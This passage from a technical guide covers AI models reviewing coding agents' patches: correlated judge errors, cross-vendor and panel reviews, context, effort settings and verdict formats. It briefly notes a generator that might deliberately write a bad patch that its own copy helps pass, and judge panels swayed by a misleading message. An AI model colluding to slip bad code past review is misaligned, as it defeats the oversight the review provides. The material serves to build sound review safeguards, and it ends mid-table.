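The first term is the probability that two independent judges would both miss by chance. The second is the added probability that both miss because they tend to make the same mistakes. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which is the probability that both judges miss, minus q², divided by q(1 − q), the variance of a single judge's misses.

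In the table, *q* is 45%, close to the rate at which Claude Opus 5.5 accepted wrong patches in the test by Shen and colleagues. The table also uses Opus's 6% rate of rejecting correct patches, applies the same correlation to those errors, and assumes that half the incoming patches are bad.

| Correlation | Bad patches that both accept | Good patches that at least one rejects | Share of accepted patches that are bad |
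|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 12% | 19% |
| .5 | 33% | 9% | 26% |
| 1 | 45% | 6% | 32% |

The bottom row also shows the result for a single judge, since a second judge that always agrees with the first adds nothing. At a correlation of .5, the second judge adds only about half the protection it would if the two were independent. It accepts about 73% of the bad patches that the first judge accepts, compared with 45% under independence.

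This is a particular problem for self-review because an agent normally submits a patch only after it has judged the patch finished. Most bad patches that reach review therefore contain faults the agent has already missed once.

Adding a second judge also nearly doubles false rejects, from 6% to about 12%, if the judges' errors are independent. The increase is smaller when their errors are more correlated, but the second judge then catches fewer of the bad patches that the first one misses.

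Both error rates vary between models. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models on matched pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs, and found that wrongly rejecting correct designs was the main failure. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones, according to the summary in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026). Requiring a second approval from judges like these could do more harm than good, because two independent reviewers that each reject 59% of correct designs would together reject 83% of them.

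Correlation matters even when judges miss little. With a *q* of 3.5%, two independent judges would both miss about 0.1% of bad designs. With a correlation of .5, they would both miss 1.8%, roughly fifteen times as many. A team that multiplies two small error rates together can badly overestimate its safety.

### What a fresh review by the same model is worth

Self-review still has some value. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) asked five models to write security-sensitive code and used a *solver*, a program that reasons mathematically about other programs, to find vulnerabilities. In a typical case, the code multiplies the number of items by the size of each to decide how much memory to reserve. If the number is large enough, the result overflows and the program reserves too little. The solver proved each vulnerability by producing an input that triggers it.

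Blain and Noiseux then gave 89 of these programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognized 70 of the 89 (79%) as vulnerable, with results ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to all 17 for Mistral Large. Asking for secure code in the first place reduced the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. The models evidently often failed to apply security knowledge when writing code that they did apply when reviewing it, so a separate review step is useful even without a second model.

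The 79% probably overstates how well a model would review its own ordinary patches, though. Every program in the review was vulnerable, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms. The models also knew what kind of problem to look for, because they were asked for a *security* review. A reviewer of ordinary patches gets no such hint, and a patch may be wrong because the model misread the issue, a mistake the same model could easily repeat as reviewer. Blain and Noiseux also didn't have the models review one another's programs, so it is unknown whether a different model would have caught any of the 19 that got through.

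A fresh review by the same model is a sensible minimum, and OpenAI uses one underlying model as both writer and reviewer. But this review should not be the only check when accepting a bad patch would do real damage. If the generator writes a bad patch on purpose, a copy of it might also help get the patch accepted.

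## Choosing reviewers: another vendor or a stronger model

Teams that want a second opinion on a generator's patches often use another company's model. Song notes that OpenAI publishes a plug-in that lets users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, send code to Codex for review. The new reviewer may miss different bugs because another company trained it, but it may also be better or worse at reviewing overall. A team should mix vendors if reviews improve because the models differ, but use the strongest reviewer it can afford, from any vendor, if they improve because the reviewer is more capable.

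### Reviews by the same model and by outside models

Song distinguishes *context independence*, where the reviewer can't see the conversation in which the generator did the work, from *model independence*, where the reviewer is a different model. A new session with the same model provides only context independence, while an outside model in a new session provides both.

The comparison of Claude Opus 4.6's reviews in old and new sessions comes from a larger experiment. Its 30 items, all in Korean, were ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. They contained 150 planted errors, including wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions. The reviewers were Opus itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of the ten conditions covered all 30 items three times, for a total of 900 sessions. A program matched the reviewers'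 findings to the planted errors by line number and keywords.

| Reviewer | Saw the original request | F1 | Planted errors found per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 32.3% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 32.1% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.0% | 29.3% |
| Opus 4.6, new session | No | 28.6% | 27.1% |
| Opus 4.6, original session | Yes | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 27.0% | 23.9% |
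| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 26.8% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, new session | Yes | 23.8% | 21.8% |
| Opus 4.6, second review in the original session | Yes | 21.7% | 22.7% |

Song compared each condition with a review by Opus, the model that wrote the work, in a new session without the request. Only the second review in the original session differed significantly from this baseline, and it was worse. No outside model was clearly better than the baseline, and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower F1 whether or not it saw the request. The largest gap between outside models, 8.3 points, was more than twice GPT-5.4's lead over Opus. This suggests that a reviewer's ability matters more than whether it comes from another vendor, although the 8.3-point gap would not remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

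Outside models found partly different errors. Song measured overlap as the number of errors that both reviews found, divided by the number that at least one of them found. Two fresh Opus reviews overlapped by 52.2% on average, compared with 46.1% for Opus and GPT-5.4 and 36.5% for Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, overlap can also be low because one review found fewer errors. If one review finds 40 errors and another finds only 10 of those 40, the overlap is 25%, even though the second review adds nothing new.

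The more useful test is how many errors a pair of reviews finds together. In the first run, Opus found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, both without the request. They shared 35, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two Opus reviews found only 64 (42.7%), a significant difference. But on the 29 items with no failed session, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. Much of the mixed pair's advantage over two Opus reviews may therefore come from GPT-5.4 finding more errors, whichever model it is paired with.

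The mixed pair also found fewer errors than it would have if the two reviewers' misses had been unrelated. The reviewers found 56 and 64 errors individually, so together they would have found about 96, but they found 85. As in the experiments on correlated errors, each model was more likely to miss an error that the other had missed.

The ranking changes for code alone. Opus in a new session had an F1 of 40.7%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with the request (37.2%) and without it (29.8%). The outside models did best on the tutorials, where all six of their conditions beat all four Opus conditions. Song gives no margins of error for these smaller groups, but a team that reviews patches shouldn't rely on the overall ranking.

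Song excluded 44 sessions. Thirty of them made up one full run of Opus reviews in the original session. Song dropped these because 92% of their findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so the findings may not have been model output. The other 14 were failed calls to outside models, which an earlier analysis had counted as reviews that found nothing. Restoring all 44 changes some scores by two or three points, but the repeated Opus review is still the only one that differs significantly.

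The matching program is a bigger concern for the 56.7% result. In the first run, 20 of the 30 Opus reviews were in English, but the program looked for Korean keywords, so it may have undercounted the errors Opus found. Results also varied between runs, with mixed pairs finding 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Opus reviews finding 30.0% to 42.7%. The published comparison uses the top of both ranges. Song also made the same comparison using published results from an older benchmark of mistakes in model answers, where the mixed pair's advantage was only 0.5 points and could be chance.

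### Claude reviewing Codex, and the reverse

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters which model writes code and which one reviews it. The study used 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in Codex, each wrote a program for every problem, then reviewed their own programs and each other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run any code. The four pairings of writer and reviewer, plus a baseline without review for each model, made six arrangements.

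| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 106 (91.4%) | – | – | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | $0.39 | 136 s |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 | $0.38 | 118 s |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 83 (71.6%) | – | – | $0.19 | 39 s |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 | $0.31 | 68 s |
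| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 | $0.44 | 112 s |

Claude's review of GPT-5.5's drafts raised the pass rate by 18.1 points, while GPT-5.5's review of Claude's drafts lowered it by 8.6 points. Both changes were statistically significant, though the second only narrowly. Claude's review cost about $1.40 per additional problem solved, and GPT-5.5's review of its own drafts cost about $0.95. Claude with no reviewer solved at least as many problems as any other arrangement and cost less than any arrangement with a reviewer.

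Mixing vendors explains little of this improvement. GPT-5.5 solved 15 more problems when it reviewed its own drafts and 21 more when Claude reviewed them. Claude's greater ability could account for the difference of six.

It is also unclear how much reviewing took place, because the reviewer had to output a complete program, either the original or a corrected version. Claude could have ignored GPT-5.5's drafts and solved the problems itself, since it solved 104 as a reviewer and 106 in its own baseline. GPT-5.5 solved 96 when reviewing Claude's drafts, which is between its own baseline of 83 and Claude's 106, as one would expect if it sometimes replaced a good program with a worse one of its own.

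Xiang and colleagues found examples of this. In one, Claude's working program kept a sorted list to find the median of a moving window of numbers. GPT-5.5 rewrote the program around a different data structure, and the new version failed the hidden tests. One of the apparent fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test software from reading the program.

A reviewer that can return only a verdict can't break code in this way. If it wrongly rejects a working patch, the patch still exists. But if the rejection automatically goes back to the coding agent, the agent may break working code while trying to fix it. A team that does this should keep the original patch until it has compared the two versions.

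The 13 broken drafts are therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-5.5 would wrongly reject a patch. Claude may also no longer be the better of the two, since both companies have released newer models. A weaker reviewer with permission to rewrite can make a stronger writer's work worse, and that result will probably hold for longer than the ranking of the two models.

### Vendor and model size as clues

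Diversity among models can help even when they are equally capable. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 200 groups of models selected for diversity with equally capable groups. Majority votes by the diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten question benchmarks, but most of the gains were small. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, the diverse groups gave 9.0 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 9.9 for the others. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100, was on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. In code review, an unanswered question would correspond to a patch passed to a person.

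Vendor is a poor predictor of how much two models' errors differ. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared judges from Google's Gemma family and Alibaba's Qwen family. The errors of the Gemma judge and the larger Qwen judge were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Replacing a judge's verdicts with those of another arrangement raised accuracy by 10.0 points when the arrangement's errors were least similar to the judge's, and by 3.0 points when they were most similar. The useful differences came from pairing a model that tended not to commit to a verdict with one that usually did. The paper compared only six arrangements, and the task was checking facts rather than code.

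*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes the similarity between vendors' models to overlapping public training data, shared benchmark targets and, in some cases, a common base model. It recommends measuring the correlation between models' errors and treating a difference in vendor as weak evidence that those errors are independent.

Size and price are also imperfect guides to a model's ability. In *RTLReviewBench*, the test on hardware designs, the small Claude Haiku 5.5 judged 97.4% of designs correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, from a larger but older line, scored 93.0%. GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer in Song's experiment, scored 83.8% because it rejected 29% of the correct designs.

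Shen and colleagues compared Opus 5.5 with two cheaper Anthropic models on their 90 ordinary Django patches. The table shows the results with all three at the same high effort setting.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 2 | $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 | 3 | $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28 | 4 | $0.008 |

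Opus made five fewer errors than Haiku on 90 patches and cost about 15 times as much, at twelve cents per review. That is still very little if a false accept could cause an outage, but the small difference in accuracy is a reason to test the cheaper model before ruling it out.

### How many reviewers to use

With several reviewers, the voting rule matters as much as the number. Suppose three reviewers have the same error rates as in the two-judge example, 45% for bad patches and 6% for good ones, and their errors are independent. A majority vote accepts a bad patch when at least two of the three miss it:

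share of bad patches accepted by a majority = 3q²(1 − q) + q³

Here *q* is each reviewer's miss rate. If all three reviewers must accept, the share is q³.

| Rule | Bad patches accepted | Good patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 45% | 6% |
| Majority of three | 43% | 1% |
| All three must accept | 9% | 17% |

A majority vote removes most of the false rejects but hardly any of the false accepts, because when each reviewer misses nearly half the bad patches, at least two of the three often accept the same one. Requiring all three to accept prevents far more false accepts but nearly triples the false rejects. If the reviewers' errors are correlated, both rules perform more like a single reviewer.

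Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested the strict rule on real model output, with a panel accepting a database query only if every judge did. Six open models from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta each wrote queries for 82 requests, and the same six models then served as judges. Ullah and Serwadda tried all 63 possible panels of one to six judges, and checked which queries were right by running them on ten databases.

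The best single judge had a Youden's J just below .4, and some judges accepted more than 60% of the wrong queries. Panels of two or three did slightly better and still accepted nearly all the correct queries. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones. Panels that included both OpenAI models were often among the best, while panels with weaker members tended to rank near the bottom. Two good judges from one vendor can therefore be more useful than a good one and a poor one from different vendors. The ranking also depended on which model wrote the queries, but five of the six models that wrote them got almost every request right, so some of those comparisons rest on very few wrong queries.

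Kudum and colleagues looked for a useful combination of their four reviewers. For pairs of one failing and one passing patch, they measured how often a reviewer rated the failing patch as more likely to fail, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Reviewer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5/Codex | 73.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.8% |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 54.5% |

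They tried averages, medians, votes, learned formulas and rules for sending patches to different reviewers. The combination they chose on the calibration patches scored 73.5% on the evaluation patches, the same as GPT-5.5/Codex alone. The best result from any method was 74.5%, and the extra point could be due to chance.

This is unsurprising for a panel with two members close to guessing. A simple average dilutes the strong reviewer's judgment with the weak ones', and a formula fitted to give the weak reviewers almost no weight ends up close to the strong reviewer's score. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from combining four good reviewers.

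Asking the strongest reviewer a second question improved accuracy more. When GPT-5.5/Codex gave both patches of a pair the same score, which happened on 9% of issues, Kudum and colleagues had it compare the two directly. This raised its accuracy from 73.5% to 76.0%. The method helps a team choose between two patches for the same issue, but it doesn't show whether a single patch is good enough to merge.

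Panels of strong reviewers have a different problem, because a single strong reviewer already leaves little to improve. In *RTLReviewBench*, a majority vote of three models from different vendors was right about 97.4% of designs, the same as the best single model. The best trio, picked after the results were known, reached 98.2%, or two more designs out of 228. Nogueira and colleagues similarly found that no group of models that write programs beat the best single one.

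Running the same reviewer several times cannot replace a panel if the reviewer returns only a verdict. *RTLReviewBench* took the majority of five answers from each of three models, and accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points, because 93% to 94% of designs got the same answer all five times. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of their Opus reviews, and none of the verdicts changed. Repetition may be more useful when a reviewer lists its findings, since Song's repeated Opus reviews had only about half of their findings in common.

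In Song's experiment, adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer alongside Opus and GPT-5.4 only raised the number of errors found from 85 to 87 out of 150.

Reviewers that normally make different mistakes can fail together if they all see the same misleading information. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) describes a test in which six open models judged safety examples after seeing a message with the wrong answer. The panel's false-alarm rate was 100%, compared with 43% when the message gave no answer. A misleading comment in a patch could affect a code-review panel in a similar way, so a team should test the whole panel with the material all its members will see.

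### A procedure for choosing reviewers

The first step is to collect patches with known outcomes from the team's own generator and code base, because results from another generator may not carry over. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that 35.0% of CodeRabbit's comments on Claude Code's pull requests suggested restructuring the code, compared with 10.5% of its comments on GitHub Copilot's. These figures describe how teams use the tools and don't show which comments were right, but they suggest that a reviewer can respond differently to different generators.

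The bad patches should be real failures. On the same 42 hardware designs, the models in *RTLReviewBench* missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones, so testing with artificial bugs can make a reviewer look safer than it is.

Next, the team runs every candidate alone on the same patches and records its false accepts, false rejects and cost. The candidate whose balance of the three best suits the team becomes the first reviewer. A further reviewer can help only with patches the first one accepts, so the team should compare the remaining candidates on those.

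Suppose the collection has 100 bad and 100 good patches. Reviewer A, the team's first choice, accepts 40 of the bad patches and 94 of the good ones. Three more candidates are available:

| Candidate | Bad patches accepted when used alone | A's 40 misses that it catches | Good patches accepted by A that it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 42 of 100 | 10 of 40 (25%) | 5 of 94 (5%) |
| C | 50 of 100 | 18 of 40 (45%) | 8 of 94 (9%) |
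| D | 50 of 100 | 20 of 40 (50%) | 47 of 94 (50%) |

B is the best of the three on its own, but C adds more to A because C's misses overlap less with A's. D catches the most of A's misses but is useless, because it rejects half of everything A accepts, good or bad, as a coin toss would. A new reviewer should therefore reject a much larger share of the bad patches that the existing reviewers accept than of the good ones.

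Whether C is worth adding depends on what share of incoming patches are bad. In this collection, it catches 18 bad patches and rejects 8 good ones. If only a tenth of the team's real patches are bad, at the same rates it would wrongly reject about four good patches for each additional bad one it catches. That may be acceptable for payment code but not for an internal dashboard.

The team should also read some of the new reviewer's catches, because a reviewer that rejects a buggy patch for the wrong reason may have been lucky. In *RTLReviewBench*, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the bug in only 41% of them.

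Small samples make these comparisons unreliable. With 40 misses, C's 45% catch rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. With 100 misses the margin is about 10 points, but the team needs 250 bad patches to get 100 misses if A misses 40% of them. If the team tries many combinations, one is likely to look good by chance, so the team should check its choice on patches it didn't use for the selection, and one reviewer is enough if the gain disappears.

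The measurements go out of date when any of the models changes, including the generator. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested three fixed judges on patches from 35 coding agents for 250 GitHub issues. After adjustment for the issue, the judges accepted failed patches from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the less capable half. An unchanged reviewer could therefore accept a larger share of the bad patches from a better generator, although that generator may write fewer of them.

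## What the judges are shown, which tools they get and how much effort they spend

A reviewer's accuracy depends on its setup as well as its model. With the same prompt and patches, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of wrong patches at one effort setting and 45% at another. A team should therefore decide what the judges see and do before comparing them or fitting calibration curves, and repeat the measurements whenever it changes the setup.

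### Diff, surrounding code or whole repository

The diff alone is the smallest input and the fastest to review, but a patch may be wrong because of code outside the diff. Suppose the program with the export bug also has an import function in another file that expects every file to start with a header row. A reviewer who sees only the diff can't know that the patched export will break the import. Kudum and colleagues gave their judges the 40 lines around each change, which would show the rest of the export function but not the import function.

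A fixed window suits an experiment because every judge sees the same material. It also suits a monitor that has to score every patch with little compute. For a reviewer, the evidence favors access to the whole repository. Trębacz and colleagues tested GPT-5 on recent commits to popular open-source projects, first with only the diff and then with repository access and the ability to run code. With only the diff, it found many important problems but raised many false alarms. With the repository and code execution, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, though the comparison doesn't show how much each addition contributed. Training the model specifically for code review improved it further.

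Some tools search the repository for code that resembles the diff and paste the results into the prompt, rather than letting the reviewer explore the repository. An error analysis in *AACR-Bench* (2026) found that these searches often returned irrelevant code. The models then reliably caught only faults visible in the diff, such as spelling mistakes and style violations. The analysis favors agents that look up code as they need it.

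How much extra context helps also depends on what the reviewer has to return. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), adding neighboring code and similar past changes raised the review score by 3.76 percentage points when the model listed every issue it found, but by only 1.16 points when it named a single main issue, perhaps because it couldn't report the other issues that the extra code revealed.

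Some material is better left out of what the judges are shown. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that reviewed 48,095 proposed code changes in 30 days at Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company. Before the changes reach any model, a program removes lists of dependency versions, compressed code and most machine-generated files. It keeps generated database migrations because they change how the company stores its data. The reviewers can search the repository, but they can't confirm that every other system using a changed interface has been updated to match.

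### Reading the code or running it

A judge that only reads code doesn't need a working installation of the project. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that first writes two to four questions about a patch, such as where the fix should take effect and what else it might break. Separate agents use read-only tools to search the repository for evidence on each question, and the judge then scores the patch. On patches for SWE-bench Verified, it scored a correct patch above an incorrect one 81.0% of the time, compared with 75.9% for GPT-5.4.

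The exploration may not explain the whole lead, since Zeng and colleagues had trained their judge on 3,700 issues. They also gave it the official fix for comparison. A team deciding whether to merge a new patch doesn't have an official fix, so the design is better suited to training coding models on problems that people have already solved.

A judge that runs code can show that a patch fails. But it needs the right versions of the project's dependencies, and *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that tests can be brittle. Coding style and other surface features can sway judges that only read the code.

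*SWE-RM* (2025) points out that tests also can't distinguish between two patches that pass the same number of them. A model that reads the patches can still score one higher. The paper reports that R2E-Gym and DeepSWE both got better results choosing among several attempts when they combined tests with such a model. For a single patch, the equivalent is to record the test results and the model's score separately and let the controller use both.

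Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends three kinds of test for checking agents' work. All three would be useful for the export patch:

- An *end-to-end test* acts as a user would. It creates an empty table, exports it and opens the file.
- A *property test* generates thousands of inputs and checks a rule that should always hold. Here the rule could be that exporting a table and importing it again returns the same table.
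- A *differential test* runs the old and new versions on the same inputs. For tables that aren't empty, the two exported files should be identical.

The property test would expose the missing header row even if nobody had thought of that fault, because the import would fail on the empty table.

A reviewer might not use the tools it has. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, every reviewer could write and run its own tests, but at low effort Opus ran none in 23 of 90 reviews and Sonnet ran none in 34. If a particular test matters, the controller should run it every time instead of leaving the choice to the reviewer.

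### What to withhold

A judge should normally not see the following:

- The writer's messages, because they present the writer's assumptions as settled and may persuade the judge to share them.
- Other judges' verdicts, because a judge that follows them no longer provides separate evidence.
- The reference fix, because a judge may reject a correct patch just for solving the problem differently. In everyday use no such fix exists, so a judge tested with one would look better than it is.
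- The hidden tests and their results, because they supply the label that the judge is supposed to predict.

Reviewers also tend to use another judge's evidence poorly. When Kudum and colleagues had them revise their probabilities using the simulated WARNING and CLEAR cards, code that calculated the same update was more accurate than the reviewer in 11 of the 12 combinations of reviewer and card reliability. This is a good reason to let the controller combine the scores. A model that merges duplicate findings, like Cloudflare's coordinator, needs the other reviewers' output, but it can run after they have finished.

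The concern about the reference fix also applies to the tests. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for security repairs, used panels of model judges to check its automated tests, and people then examined cases where a panel and the tests disagreed. As a result, *CWE-bench* replaced tests that assumed the structure of the official fix with tests of how the program behaves.

A judge with tools might find information that was left out of its prompt. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues ran each review in a container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the project. The reviewer, running in Claude Code, got the issue text and the Django code as it stood before the official fix, with the patch added as one anonymous commit. The container could connect only to the model's API, so the reviewer couldn't open the GitHub discussion or download the fix. A program checked the starting code for withheld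 material before every call.

However, a container can't remove what the model learned in training. When Opus was shown only the issue text, with no code or tools, it reproduced 67% of the lines in the official fixes that didn't already appear in the issue. It reproduced all of these lines for 38 of 67 issues.

This knowledge did not seem to help. At medium effort, Opus accepted 18 of 28 wrong patches (64%) when it could recall the whole fix, but 7 of 26 (27%) when it could recall only part of it. The gap was smaller at low and high effort, about 25 percentage points, but in the same direction. The model may compare the patch with the fix it remembers and accept anything similar, without checking the code carefully. The well-known issues may also be harder to review. Either way, Opus might do better or worse on a company's private code, where it has no fix to remember.

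### When the writer's messages help

One reason to withhold the writer's messages is the experiment by Khullar and colleagues, in which models overrated their own patches when they judged them in the same conversation. A different model that reads the conversation as a record may be less affected, and the messages may even help it by showing what the writer assumed.

In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 339 patches that three coding agents wrote for 113 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed every patch in two review tools. To evaluate its reviews, the researchers had a model compare each patch with the official solution and list the problems, 882 in all. They had first tried this method on 100 human-reviewed pull requests, where it recovered 81% of the reviewers' comments.

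| What the reviewer had besides the patch and repository | Problems found | Problems found that explained a test failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% | 22.9% |
| The writer's full record, including commands and output | 25.9% | – |
| The full record, consulted after a first look at the code | 27.1% | 32.5% |
| The task description and the writer's messages | 29.0% | 30.8% |
| A list of questions, each linked to evidence in the record | 30.4% | 40.4% |

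In one case, the writer was adding a new way to convert data in a Python library and wrote that conversion rules set by users would still apply. The reviewer tested this claim by setting up a rule that should always return 999 and running the new code. The result was 1, which showed that the code ignored the rule.

The comparison has a serious flaw, because the reviewer in the first row didn't get the task description. Some of the improvement may come from knowing what the patch was supposed to do. A group with the description but no messages would have separated the effect of the description from that of the messages. The last column is also based on only 51 problems. The scores count only the listed problems that a reviewer found, not how many of its other comments were wrong.

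The full record was a poor way to supply the information. Reviewers opened only about 10% of its text. On patches that GPT-5.6 Sol had written itself, reviewers given the full record found fewer problems, but only by one or two out of 185.

The reviews without the record were still useful, because in every setup they found problems that the best method missed. A sensible arrangement is to withhold the messages from the judges whose scores the controller combines, and to show the messages to a separate reviewer that looks for specific faults. That reviewer should treat each message as a claim to test, and should report only problems it can demonstrate in the code.

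### The issue and the requirements

Requirements differ from the writer's messages because they define what a correct patch is. Song's experiment gave mixed results on whether to withhold them. The two weaker outside reviewers scored slightly higher overall without the request, though the difference could be chance, while the strongest did better on code with it.

A judge reviewing a patch should see the issue the patch is meant to resolve. Without it, the judge can notice that an exported file has no header row, but can't tell whether the patch was meant to stop a crash or change the file format. A team can run a second review without the issue for a fresh look at the code's internal consistency, but that review shouldn't be used to judge whether the patch does its job.

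### Grounds for rejection

A model asked only to find faults will usually report some. Cloudflare began by giving a model a diff and asking for bugs, and got vague suggestions, invented syntax errors and advice to add error handling that was already there. Its prompts now list what each reviewer should ignore. The security reviewer, for example, must not flag theoretical risks that need unlikely conditions, or problems in code the patch doesn't affect. The company considers these exclusions the most valuable part of the prompt. Its reviews now average about 1.2 findings each.

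*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) measured how often models reject correct code. It paired correct and buggy solutions to more than 700 short programming tasks and asked five models whether each program met its requirement. One prompt asked only for yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third also asked for a fix if the answer was no. The table shows the share of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks.

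| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

All five models rejected more correct programs when the prompt asked for a fix as well as a verdict than when it asked only for a verdict. They also accepted fewer buggy programs, so the longer prompt made them stricter but not reliably better at telling good code from bad. The prompts asked for the verdict first, which suggests that the request for a fix was enough to bias the models toward finding a fault.

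In 48% of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would trigger it. In another 14%, it relied on a requirement it had invented.

Jin and Chen then used each proposed fix to check the rejection. They ran the original program and the fixed version on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed, they overturned the rejection. On HumanEval, this cut the average share of correct programs rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%, but for most models, slightly more buggy programs were accepted. The improvement depends on good tests. The correct programs in the study were the benchmark's own solutions, which should pass its tests. A team whose tests miss important cases would also overturn some justified rejections.

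These models are old and had no tools, and current reviewers can do much better. In the reviews by Shen and colleagues, Opus 5.5 rejected only 2 of 35 correct patches at every effort setting. Their prompt allowed reviewers to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. Remarks on style, security, performance and complexity counted as feedback. A team that copies this prompt should therefore know that it allows rejection for a security hole only if the hole also falls under one of those two grounds.

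Trębacz and colleagues found that instructions can set a reviewer anywhere between reporting only the most critical and certain problems and reporting as many as possible. They chose to miss some bugs to get fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many. An automatic gate may need a different balance, since nobody has to read its output.

Irrelevant wording can also change a verdict. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), small models were asked to choose the better of two pieces of code. Some cues in the prompt made them far more accurate when the better code came first and far less accurate when it came second. Larger models may be less affected, but a team should still keep the prompt's wording fixed and test the judge again if the wording has to change.

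### The verdict format and malformed answers

The controller needs an answer that ordinary code can read. A strict format can also discourage vague objections by requiring evidence for each one. For the export patch, a reviewer could return this:

```
{
  "failure_probability": 0.60,
  "findings": [
    {
      "severity": "critical",
      "requirement": "Exporting an empty table should work",
      "input": "a table with two columns and no rows",
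      "expected": "a file with a header row",
      "observed": "an empty file"
    }
  ]
}
```

The *requirement* and *input* fields follow Jin and Chen's suggestion that reviewers cite the exact requirement and give a concrete example of the failure. The severity labels could follow Cloudflare's, which are "critical", "warning" and "suggestion". Cloudflare reserves "critical" for problems that will cause an outage or that an attacker could exploit.

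Findings and the verdict should be in separate fields because reviewers sometimes describe a defect and accept the patch anyway. Across the three models and three effort settings that Shen and colleagues tested, reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the feedback named the defect that the failing test checked for. The reviewer may have decided that the issue didn't require the tested behavior. If the controller reads the findings as well as the verdict, it could send any accepted patch with a serious finding to a person.

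Some answers will not follow the required format. Opus returned a usable verdict in all 270 of its reviews, but Sonnet returned 10 malformed verdicts and Haiku 5. The controller should retry such a call up to a fixed number of times and then record that there is no verdict. Cloudflare, for example, retries when a model reaches its output limit and stops mid-answer. The controller should never treat a missing verdict as an acceptance, and it should count an empty list of findings as a clean review only if the call finished normally.

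Cloudflare also switches to an older version of a model when the current one is overloaded. This keeps reviews moving, but different models then score different patches. A team that relies on calibrated probabilities needs to calibrate the backup model separately or send the patches it scores to a person.

### How much effort a review needs

Many current models have an *effort* setting that controls how much work they do before answering, including how long they reason and how often they use tools. Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each review the same 90 Django patches at low, medium and high effort, 810 reviews in total. They registered their plan for the Opus reviews in advance and treated the other two models' results as exploratory.

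| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review | Reviews with no thinking (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
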